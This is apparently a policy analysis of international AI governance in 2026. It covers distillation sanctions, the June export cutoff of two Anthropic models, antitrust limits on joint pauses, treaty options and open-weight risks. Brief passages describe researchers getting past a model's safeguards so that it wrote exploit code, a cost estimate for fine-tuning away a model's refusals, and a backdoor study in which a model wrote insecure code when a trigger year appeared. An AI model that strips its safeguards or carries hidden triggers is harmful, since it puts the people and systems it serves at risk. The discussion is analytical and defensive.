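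The Commerce Department put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025, under its Chinese name, Zhipu, yet the company was distilling GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, according to the September advisory. A second listing would add nothing. Zhou reports that as of October 2026 the government had not listed any company over distillation, so the other five had not been penalized for it either. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the American plans would frighten Chinese laboratories, and the Center for Data Innovation warns that state-backed companies may simply come to accept sanctions as part of doing business.

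Sanctions would hurt Alibaba more, because it sells cloud services abroad and has shares listed in New York, but they would also be harder to impose, because American investors and customers would share the losses. A credible policy would also give companies a way to get the penalties lifted if they stopped. The Senate bill's public list covers only attacks from the past year, so a company that stopped would drop off, but the bill sets no similar end date for the export ban or the asset freeze.

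Resellers may be a better target than the developers, because they have no frontier model or government strategy to defend. Suppose a reseller that provides access through false accounts keeps 10% of the $480,000, or $48,000. Even with only a 5% chance of being caught, a $1 million penalty would make the trade unprofitable. Both bills cover resellers, though the Senate bill exempts tools that only help people in censored countries reach the internet. Penalties would be most effective against resellers with offices, bank accounts or servers in coalition countries.

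If the Chinese government values a leading model for military reasons, G may be far larger than any commercial saving, and no realistic fine would exceed it. The coalition would then have to rely on making the copies worse.

### Research, competition and bought conversations

Critics worry that rules against copying would mainly protect the companies that asked for them. A provider's ban on training competing models can apply to a university group that distils a small model to study how deception spreads, or a start-up that wants to avoid paying a frontier company for every request. The Center for Data Innovation supports the House bill but wants changes to protect legitimate research. Sokhansanj opposes any new property right in a model's answers, because it would let a few large developers control what everyone else can learn from those answers.

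This criticism is right about the Senate bill's definition, but a narrower definition would answer most of it. The law could cover only copying that involves both deception, such as using false identities or returning after losing access, and a scale far beyond ordinary research. Civil courts would still handle open breaches of a provider's terms. Large-scale copying through accounts opened without deception would then escape the sanctions, but the provider knows who those customers are and can stop serving them.

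A related complaint is that frontier developers trained their models on books, websites and software that other people wrote, mostly without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The same distinction would suit distillation, since learning from someone's output can be lawful even when the way of getting it is not. The complaint is a good reason to deny frontier companies stronger rights than authors have, but it doesn't make a copied model without safeguards any safer.

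Developers can also copy a model without false accounts by buying conversations that other people have had with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct attacks. The House committees found that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Computer-misuse law is little help against buyers of such conversations because they never access the provider's computers. They also never agreed to the provider's terms.

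The seller is easier to reach. Providers could forbid customers to resell conversations in bulk, and privacy law already restricts some of these sales because people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. A 2024 American law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive personal data to companies under Chinese control. It would not cover coding conversations that contain nothing personal, which are probably the most valuable to a copier. Banning the sale of those conversations would also hurt the many legitimate businesses that produce training data. Some copying through this route will therefore continue under any law a democracy is likely to pass.

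### What allied law would have to match

A copier needs only one country where it can open accounts, so if only the United States legislates, resellers will move elsewhere. The September advisory calls for a response that includes allied nations, and the Senate bill would require a diplomatic strategy for working with them. The Center for Data Innovation points out that existing American law has no framework for this.

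Criminal law would need the least change. Most of the likely members belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which already requires them to make unauthorised access to computers a crime. They would have to agree that using false identities to return after a ban counts as unauthorised access. Trade-secret law is less promising as a common basis, because both American and EU law let people study a product they obtained lawfully.

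Resellers and cloud platforms would have to check customers to the same standard in every member country, ideally with the same test of ultimate ownership that governments use for rented chips. Members would also need to let providers exchange evidence across borders. In Europe, this would require clearance under competition and data-protection law, with limits on which account details a company may send to an American competitor.

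Sanctions would be the hardest part to match. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments, and some would hesitate to punish Alibaba based on an advisory that contains incorrect dates. The governments could more easily agree to exclude a company's paid services from government contracts if it is proven to have copied a model. Each member can do this under its own purchasing rules.

Allies would also want the protection to be reciprocal. The Senate bill protects only models with American owners, so it would not penalize a company that copied Mistral's private models. A common rule would have to cover every member's developers and apply to American copiers too. Otherwise, France would be helping to enforce OpenAI's terms of service while its own companies remained exposed to American sanctions.

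## Disagreements among the democracies themselves

Likely coalition members disagree about whether to make safety rules binding, who should bear the cost of export controls, and how far to rely on the United States for access to the best models. The last question became urgent in June 2026, when a US order cut allies off from two American models.

### Binding law or voluntary rules

The US government opposes international AI regulation on principle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and leaves developing countries behind. He wants each country to write its own rules for particular uses of AI.

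Other officials leave more room for cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies". But he also said the administration was discussing joint work on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, and had not decided how to proceed. Amodei's June design avoids part of the American objection because it has no central body and leaves each state's authority intact. It still requires testing, which the administration has declined to make mandatory even at home.

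The EU takes nearly the opposite view. Helberg said in Brussels in April that the EU's rules were driving American companies away. The European Commission has repeatedly answered such complaints by saying its digital laws are not negotiable. It has made some concessions, proposing in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, but it did not propose to delay the duties on frontier models.

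| Government | Binding rules for frontier developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None at federal level | None |
| EU | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK | None. The government promised a law in 2024 but had published no bill by the end of 2025 | None |
| Japan | A 2025 law asks companies to cooperate and lets the government investigate and advise | None |
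| South Korea | Risk management for models above 10²⁶ FLOP, since January 2026 | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the largest European fine for these duties would be $600 million, or 30,000 times the largest Korean fine. South Korea has also promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. Japan and South Korea want to attract AI investment, and the UK has focused on testing expertise instead of legislation. All three could probably accept a common duty to submit models for testing, but only the EU has penalties large enough to discourage a frontier developer from ignoring it.

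### Federal law against state law

Americans also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to limit state AI laws. When members of Congress asked Kratsios in January which state rules counted as "onerous", he gave few details, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress to act. In March, the White House published a framework that recommended overriding state rules (LexBlog, 2026).

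Batycka's *Why the White House rejects strict AI regulation* reports that the framework puts voluntary agreements ahead of detailed federal requirements, and that Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect the states' authority. Amodei also prefers one national standard, but said in a 2025 statement that Anthropic backed California's SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

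The effect on allies would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal law with mandatory testing would give them a single American authority to deal with. If Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with only voluntary commitments, the United States would have no binding rules for other countries to match. California can't make its own binding agreements with foreign governments, because the US Constitution requires states to get Congress's consent.

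### The June 2026 cutoff

Although the Trump administration opposes binding rules, it imposed one on a single company in June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump's executive order sets up voluntary government access to models up to 30 days before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners |
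| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign person to use either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| June 23 | An American customer with employees in Canada sues |
| June 26 | The department lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Within about a day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei. As quoted by News Times (2026), the licence requirement covered any "foreign person" wherever located,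 so it included Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that it could comply only by shutting both models down, because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets it require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Officials can apply that regulation by writing privately to one company, without publishing a rule.

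This use of both powers was new, and the legal argument for it looks weak. The department had previously tried to control model weights, but never a model itself. BIS had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A foreign customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets text back, while the model stays on its server. Although the regulation concerns particular countries, the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians. The department lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, so a court may never rule on whether they were legal.

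The public evidence of an emergency is also thin. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write an equivalent exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

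The government published no technical case for the controls. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it. Rasser notes that the Pentagon had been in open conflict with Anthropic since March, so an observer could suspect retaliation, but argues that even a sound technical case needed a proper process.

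To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its models and a share of its computing power. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. At the government's request, another developer had already limited a new model to partners whose names it had shared with officials. So by the end of June the United States had something close to compulsory testing, but no law defined what a company must do to pass.

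### What the cutoff did to trust

American allies got no special treatment. When Downing Street asked for a British exemption, the White House said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO lost access without notice. Only days earlier, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic. The European Commission now had to discuss it with the White House.

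The Commission's spokesman said such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported. French politicians from the left, centre and right called for independence from American technology, and one of them, Gabriel Attal, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reported that the order strengthened calls in India for a national AI programme, including a proposed fund of $5 billion a year. Four months earlier in New Delhi, Kratsios had told governments "They build it; it's yours", referring to AI infrastructure that American companies could build for them.

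Perhaps the best criticism of the order came from a writer for IAPP, who said it sorted people by nationality instead of by threat. If Anthropic had been able to tell its customers apart by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, but a French hospital could not.

The immediate damage was small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and that most European businesses did not need the strongest model, except for some cyberdefence work. It also correctly predicted that the two sides would reach an agreement.

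The longer-term effect comes from what buyers now expect. Suppose a power company loses €100,000 for each day it can't use an American model, so an 18-day interruption costs €1.8 million. A backup from another supplier costs €50,000 a year. If the company thinks there is a 1% chance of such an interruption each year, its expected annual loss is €18,000, and the backup isn't worth buying. At 5%, the expected loss rises to €90,000, which justifies buying the backup. One cutoff could easily raise a buyer's estimate from 1% to 5%.

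This matters for the coalition because access to chips and models is the main reward for joining. A government asked to give up sales to China in return for that access will value it less if the United States can withdraw it at short notice. The United States is unlikely to give up its emergency powers, but it could promise members some notice, show its evidence to their security-cleared officials, and restrict only the dangerous function where possible. Rasser proposes an American agency legally required to choose proportionate remedies, and a path towards mutual recognition with allies.

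### Who gives up the sales

Export controls on chipmaking equipment cost some allies far more than others. If ASML earns €30 billion a year, a fifth of it from China, and new controls halve those sales, it would lose €3 billion a year. By comparison, a testing agency with 50 specialists, at $400,000 each including overheads, would cost $20 million a year. The Dutch would therefore bear a much larger visible cost than the American government, while the main commercial benefit, weaker Chinese competition, would go to American developers.

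Japan's position is similar, since China has provided around 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in some recent years. South Korea has a different problem because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory-chip factories in China, which need foreign tools and repairs. In 2025 the United States withdrew the companies' standing permission to bring in American equipment and replaced it with yearly licences. A countrywide ban on equipment could hit these factories as well as Chinese-owned ones, unless it exempted plants owned by companies from allied countries.

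Nvidia and the American toolmakers have also lost sales in China. But a Dutch minister can fairly ask why Washington may license H200 sales to China and collect a share of the revenue while the Netherlands must stop selling chipmaking tools there.

Guaranteed chip deliveries would partly compensate allies. Early access to models like Mythos Preview might be worth more, because allied banks and power companies could repair flaws at the same time as their American counterparts. The United States would give up very little by granting it. Allies also have some power to insist on access. AI Frontiers argues that the United States can't indefinitely restrict its models while depending on allied machines, memory, testing and customers.

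### Who counts as a democracy

Amodei's coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies", but he doesn't say who would decide which countries qualify. Such choices can be awkward. The United States invited Pakistan and Iraq to President Biden's first Summit for Democracy in 2021, but not Singapore or Hungary. Using the membership of an existing organization such as the OECD would not solve the problem, since the OECD includes Hungary and Türkiye but not India, Singapore or Taiwan.

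Judging countries by how they use AI would be better than arguing over whether they count as democracies. Amodei wants members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States. These include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to government purchases of personal data that would otherwise require legal authority to collect. The United States, the coalition's most important member, hasn't adopted these safeguards and so would not currently meet this standard.

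The Gulf monarchies are the hardest case. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not democracies, but they have cheap energy and a great deal of money, and they want to host some of the world's largest data centres. In November 2025 the United States authorised one company in each country to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If those chips are at least as fast as the B200, either company could train the 400-billion-parameter example model in about four weeks.

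Excluding the Gulf states would give them a reason to buy Huawei's chips instead. Full membership would give governments with extensive surveillance systems a say in rules against surveillance. Associate status would probably work best. Gulf data centres could receive chips if they accepted inspections, customer checks and protected hardware for the most dangerous models, but their governments would have no vote on standards. They might refuse those terms, particularly since the United States has already approved sales without requiring them to join anything.

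### When competitors agree to slow down

American antitrust law complicates any agreement among the developers. In his September essay, Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause could violate the US Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks like one of these, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or sell a product.

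| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each contracts with a shared auditor that can trigger a pause | Uncertain, since one company's failed test may stop another's work |
| All sign an agreement to pause | High |
| All obey a law that requires a pause | Very low |

Written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would help make a pause work, but they would also make it easier to challenge in court because they help prove that an agreement exists. Safety may not be a valid defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

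A company that loses such a case pays three times the damage. If customers proved that a six-week delay had cost them $500 million, the developers would owe $1.5 billion. A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Supporters of an exemption argue that fear of these lawsuits deters even harmless cooperation. An earlier Lawfare article therefore suggested a legal safe harbour for safety work, modelled on the one for sharing cybersecurity information.

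The proposal has opponents on the left and the right. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to form a cartel. Much of what the companies want to do is also already fairly safe legally. They can each adopt the same published standard without agreeing on output, and Congress has limited the damages that registered research ventures and standards bodies face.

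Opponents of an antitrust exemption are right that common test methods and incident reports need clear guidance more than an exemption. They are less convincing about a joint slowdown, which carries a real legal risk. That risk is a reason for Congress to require the slowdown, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If Congress chose an exemption instead, it should be temporary, cover only named safety measures and require a government official to attend the talks.

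An American antitrust exemption would not protect the companies abroad. EU law forbids agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. The Commission can allow agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but a coalition would need both the Commission and the other members' competition authorities to approve the same text.

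### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Since 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. In October 2026 he objected to a bill that he said Anthropic had written, arguing that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

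Some people other than Trump's allies share the suspicion. Noah (2026) argues for regulation in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's latest proposals in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*.

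Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP no longer marks the frontier. But Anthropic's June framework also includes a company-size test. If the bill keeps that test, most startups will be exempt however much compute they use, and the developers with the most reason for concern will be those just above the size threshold.

Consider two developers, one with $20 billion in yearly revenue and one with $500 million. For both, new models bring in 30% of revenue.

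| Cost of the rules | Large developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and audits, $20 million a year | 0.1% of revenue | 4% of revenue |
| A six-week delay to new models | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| A secure facility, $345 million once | 1.7% | 69% |

Testing delays hurt both companies in proportion to their size, but the large developer loses far more money, almost $700 million, so the delays are hard to explain as a scheme to enrich it. A security rule, by contrast, would shut smaller developers out if it required every covered company to build its own SL4 facility, so governments should let them rent space in a shared one.

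Large American developers gain most from the proposed rules that restrict others. Chip controls and penalties for distillation weaken their cheapest competitors while placing little burden on the developers themselves. The charge of self-interest is therefore stronger against these measures than against testing, although a measure can serve a company's interests and still be justified.

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column published in The Alpena News and The Patriot Post, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. The board, which regulated American airlines, did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. But it controlled routes, fares and entry to the market. Congress abolished those controls starting in 1978 and kept the safety regulation, and new airlines appeared. An AI agency should likewise have the power to assess whether a model is safe, but never to decide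 whether the market needs another developer.

AI companies can also capture evaluators through the prospect of a job. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. Paying evaluators more would help, as would the waiting periods in Anthropic's framework.

Leaving AI unregulated does not prevent regulatory capture either. Rasser argues that the June shutdown was an example, because one company's unverified claims about another's product led to a worldwide ban. The shutdown also counts against the idea that Anthropic controls its regulators. Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block models, and an official then used a cruder version of that power to block its newest product for 18 days.

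### Treaty, executive agreement or matching laws

Governments could put the common rules into several legal forms, and the ones that last longest usually take longest to agree.

| Form | What it needs in the United States | Likely speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Several years | High, though a president may withdraw |
| Executive agreement | The president's signature | Months | Low |
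| Agreement authorised by Congress | A majority in both houses | One to four years | Fairly high |
| Matching national laws | An ordinary law in each country | One to several years, at different times | Each country can repeal its own |

A treaty is a poor fit for a technology that changes every few months. Its supporters might not find 67 votes in the US Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The EU can be just as slow, because every member state has to ratify an agreement that covers both EU and national powers. Some national parliaments had still not approved the EU's 2016 trade agreement with Canada nine years later, although most of it had applied provisionally since 2017.

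An executive agreement is much faster than a treaty, but the next president can cancel it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A president also can't use such an agreement to create duties that American law doesn't already allow, so mandatory testing would still need Congress.

Matching laws avoid both problems but depend on many legislatures. If each of ten countries has an independent 80% chance of passing its law within two years, the chance that all ten do so is 11%, while the chance that at least six do is 97%. The laws should therefore take effect once a set number of countries have passed them. Equipment controls leave less room for failure because they need the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and under the same assumption the chance that all three succeed is 51%.

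The CLOUD Act of 2018, an American law on electronic evidence, offers a useful compromise. It sets out the protections a foreign government must have before its police can request data directly from American companies. The executive branch negotiates with each country and certifies that it qualifies, and Congress has 180 days to object. The UK signed the first agreement in 2019, and it took effect in 2022. Congress could do the same for AI by defining the testing and security rules a partner needs and the access to chips and models it gets in return. Officials could then add countries one at a time and update technical thresholds in an annex. A Commerce Secretary could not withdraw the guarantee of access by letter, because it would be in a statute.

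This approach would also make it easier to include Taiwan. Most of the likely members don't recognise its government and would not sign a treaty with it, but its legislature can pass a matching law. The United States already makes agreements with Taiwan through unofficial representative offices.

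## Countries outside the group, China and open-weight models

Matching laws might let a few democracies start quickly, but well over a hundred countries, including China, would have no part in them.

### The case for including everyone

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) responded to Amodei's June essay within days. Ryan agrees that governments should be able to keep dangerous models off the market, but argues that a closed group can't deal with dangers that cross borders. A pathogen designed with a model's help would infect people whatever their government's alliances. Ryan also argues that inspectors need to look where the risks are, which may be in countries the members distrust, and that governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write.

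*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals based on similar reasons and adds that competition between states could lead each to neglect safety.

Amodei's essay already gave a partial answer. The group would start with democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. He wants democracies to stay ahead in the meantime because he thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Ryan objects that wider membership is only an aspiration in this plan. The essay doesn't say what China would have to do to join, or why it would want to.

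A partial system could still remove much of the risk. Suppose twelve companies can build dangerous models, and each has a 5% yearly chance of causing a disaster without testing and a 2% chance with it. If no company is tested, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is 46%. It falls to 29% if the coalition tests nine of the companies, and to 22% if all twelve are tested. Testing nine companies therefore provides about 70% of the benefit of testing all twelve. But if the other three rushed because the coalition had shut them out, and the risk from each doubled to 10%, the chance of at least one disaster would be 39%.

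### What happened with nuclear technology

Ryan points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. But the treaty and the agency were only part of the nonproliferation system.

| Body | Period | Members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | 1949–1994 | The United States and its allies | Keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and China |
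| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | About 190 countries | Inspections, in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1975 | Seven at first, 48 now | Common conditions on nuclear exports |

The suppliers formed their group after India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. This supports Amodei's argument, since a few exporters had to close a gap left by a treaty open to everyone. But the group's seven founders included the Soviet Union, so Amodei's plan for chips is closer to COCOM, which existed to deny technology to an adversary.

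The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty despite COCOM. An allied embargo and a wider safety agreement can therefore coexist, as long as joining one doesn't depend on joining the other.

AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so they would mostly have to count chips. Ryan acknowledges that verification can also fail for political reasons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after almost a decade of negotiations, and the convention still has no inspectors. Ryan takes the rejection as a reason to start early, and wants a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI. That is sensible, but the process could fail in the same way.

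Many of the wider treaties that researchers have proposed would also require more of governments than the coalition would. According to Scholefield and colleagues, proposed thresholds for regulation run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and one draft would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Training the 400-billion-parameter example model would take almost four times that much compute, so under that draft governments would have to outlaw products that their companies already sell. Under Scholefield and colleagues' own, milder proposal, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a threshold and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

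### Models that anyone can download

A coalition can require tests for models that companies sell in its markets. But a Chinese developer can publish weights online without selling anything there, and nobody can recall the files once people have copied them.

Any safeguards the developer added are also easy to remove. Suppose 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each are enough to train away the example model's refusals. Training on them would take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Sixteen H100s, enough to hold the model, could do it in about five minutes at half their peak speed.

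The protection that testing provides therefore lasts only until someone outside the group publishes a comparable model. If an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview nine months after its announcement, defenders would have had nine months to repair their software. That time would be useful, but it could be short. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 39 points on a ranking based on users' votes. A 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model's answer about 55% of the time. The votes measure which answers people like, so the gap in hacking or biology could be much wider or narrower.

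In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed an open letter defending open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that a ban would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said it also would not address his greatest worry, a powerful model that China trains in secret for its army and security services.

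Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The second claim is more plausible for software, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw. Amodei fears that in biology an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

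Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but concedes that these would have to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board". This concession weakens the case for a democracies-only testing system. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too.

The same test would also affect developers differently. A closed model with a dangerous ability could pass because of its filters, while an open model with the same ability would fail because users can remove its filters. This is reasonable on safety grounds, but it would help companies like Anthropic that sell only closed models. To test open models fairly, coalition members could at least fine-tune them for misuse before release and measure how dangerous they become, as OpenAI did with its own open-weight model in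 2025.

In their November report on dependence on Chinese models, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

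A Chinese model downloaded to an American server doesn't need to send anything to China, so the main technical worry is hidden behaviour. Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that they could train a model to write insecure code only when its prompt contained a certain year, and that ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A narrow rule barring power stations and military contractors from using Chinese models is therefore easier to justify than a general ban, though neither would stop a criminal from downloading one.

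### China's rules and its rival organisation

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. No American federal law requires this. A Chinese technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions sampled in a test. Many of the questions concern political content. The rules focus on public services inside China, so they are poorly suited to weights that a developer publishes for foreigners to download.

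Chinese regulators therefore have the staff and legal powers to test models before release, but mostly use them to enforce censorship. They could add tests for cyber and biological risks without building a new system. Foreign governments would still have trouble accepting the results, because the same officials would be responsible for both.

China has also offered other countries an alternative to American leadership. In July President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). Xi's government has said since 2023 that it opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Chinese officials are considering limits on overseas access to Chinese models. If adopted, these limits would do more to restrict Chinese open-weight models than any US law could.

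China regularly responds to new chip controls by promising "necessary measures", and its rare-earth rules of October 2025 are the best guide to what these might be. The rules would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or $10,000 of a $10 million machine. China suspended the rules weeks later as part of a truce with the United States, but access to rare earths was still in dispute in November 2026. The coalition would have to maintain its chip controls despite a similar threat to its members' car and electronics factories.

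### The letter to 35 countries

In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The letter, which does not mention China, would have warned them that they could not belong to both the American-led group and a competing one. The draft described joining Pax Silica as a commitment and "not merely a membership subscription" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*).

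Kazakhstan seems to have prompted it. The country joined Pax Silica in June and then China's framework, and is the only one known to have joined both. Both sides want its large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need. According to ChinaTechNews, China replied that making countries choose would hold back global progress.

Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether officials would change it first. Since then, no one has publicly confirmed that it was sent. In September the United States itself agreed to a formal AI dialogue with China, which would make such a demand harder to defend.

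An exclusive group makes some sense for chip controls, because a member that passes chips to China defeats the purpose of the controls, but it makes no sense for safety tests or incident reports. If Kazakhstan had to leave one of the two organisations, the coalition could lose a country that was willing to sign the Call for Control in September and might otherwise follow the coalition's testing rules.

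### The US–China incident channel

The two governments held their first AI talks under Trump in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Wang notes that CNN had just reported a near miss from the spring. A report that an American intelligence analyst prepared with a chatbot wrongly said that a Chinese cargo ship was taking nuclear components to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Wang infers that the incident and the talks are connected, but neither government has linked them.

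On September 25 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts, which closely agree except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI".

Trump's own statements have been less consistent. The day before the announcement, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Four days after the announcement, he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). When the two met in Shenzhen on November 19, he said they had agreed that "minimum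 guardrails" would be good but had not defined "minimum". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he also rejected strong regulation that day. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

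Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has gone furthest on testing, saying on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Gilad Abiri argues for this in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). An incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the governments to discuss what developers must do beforehand.

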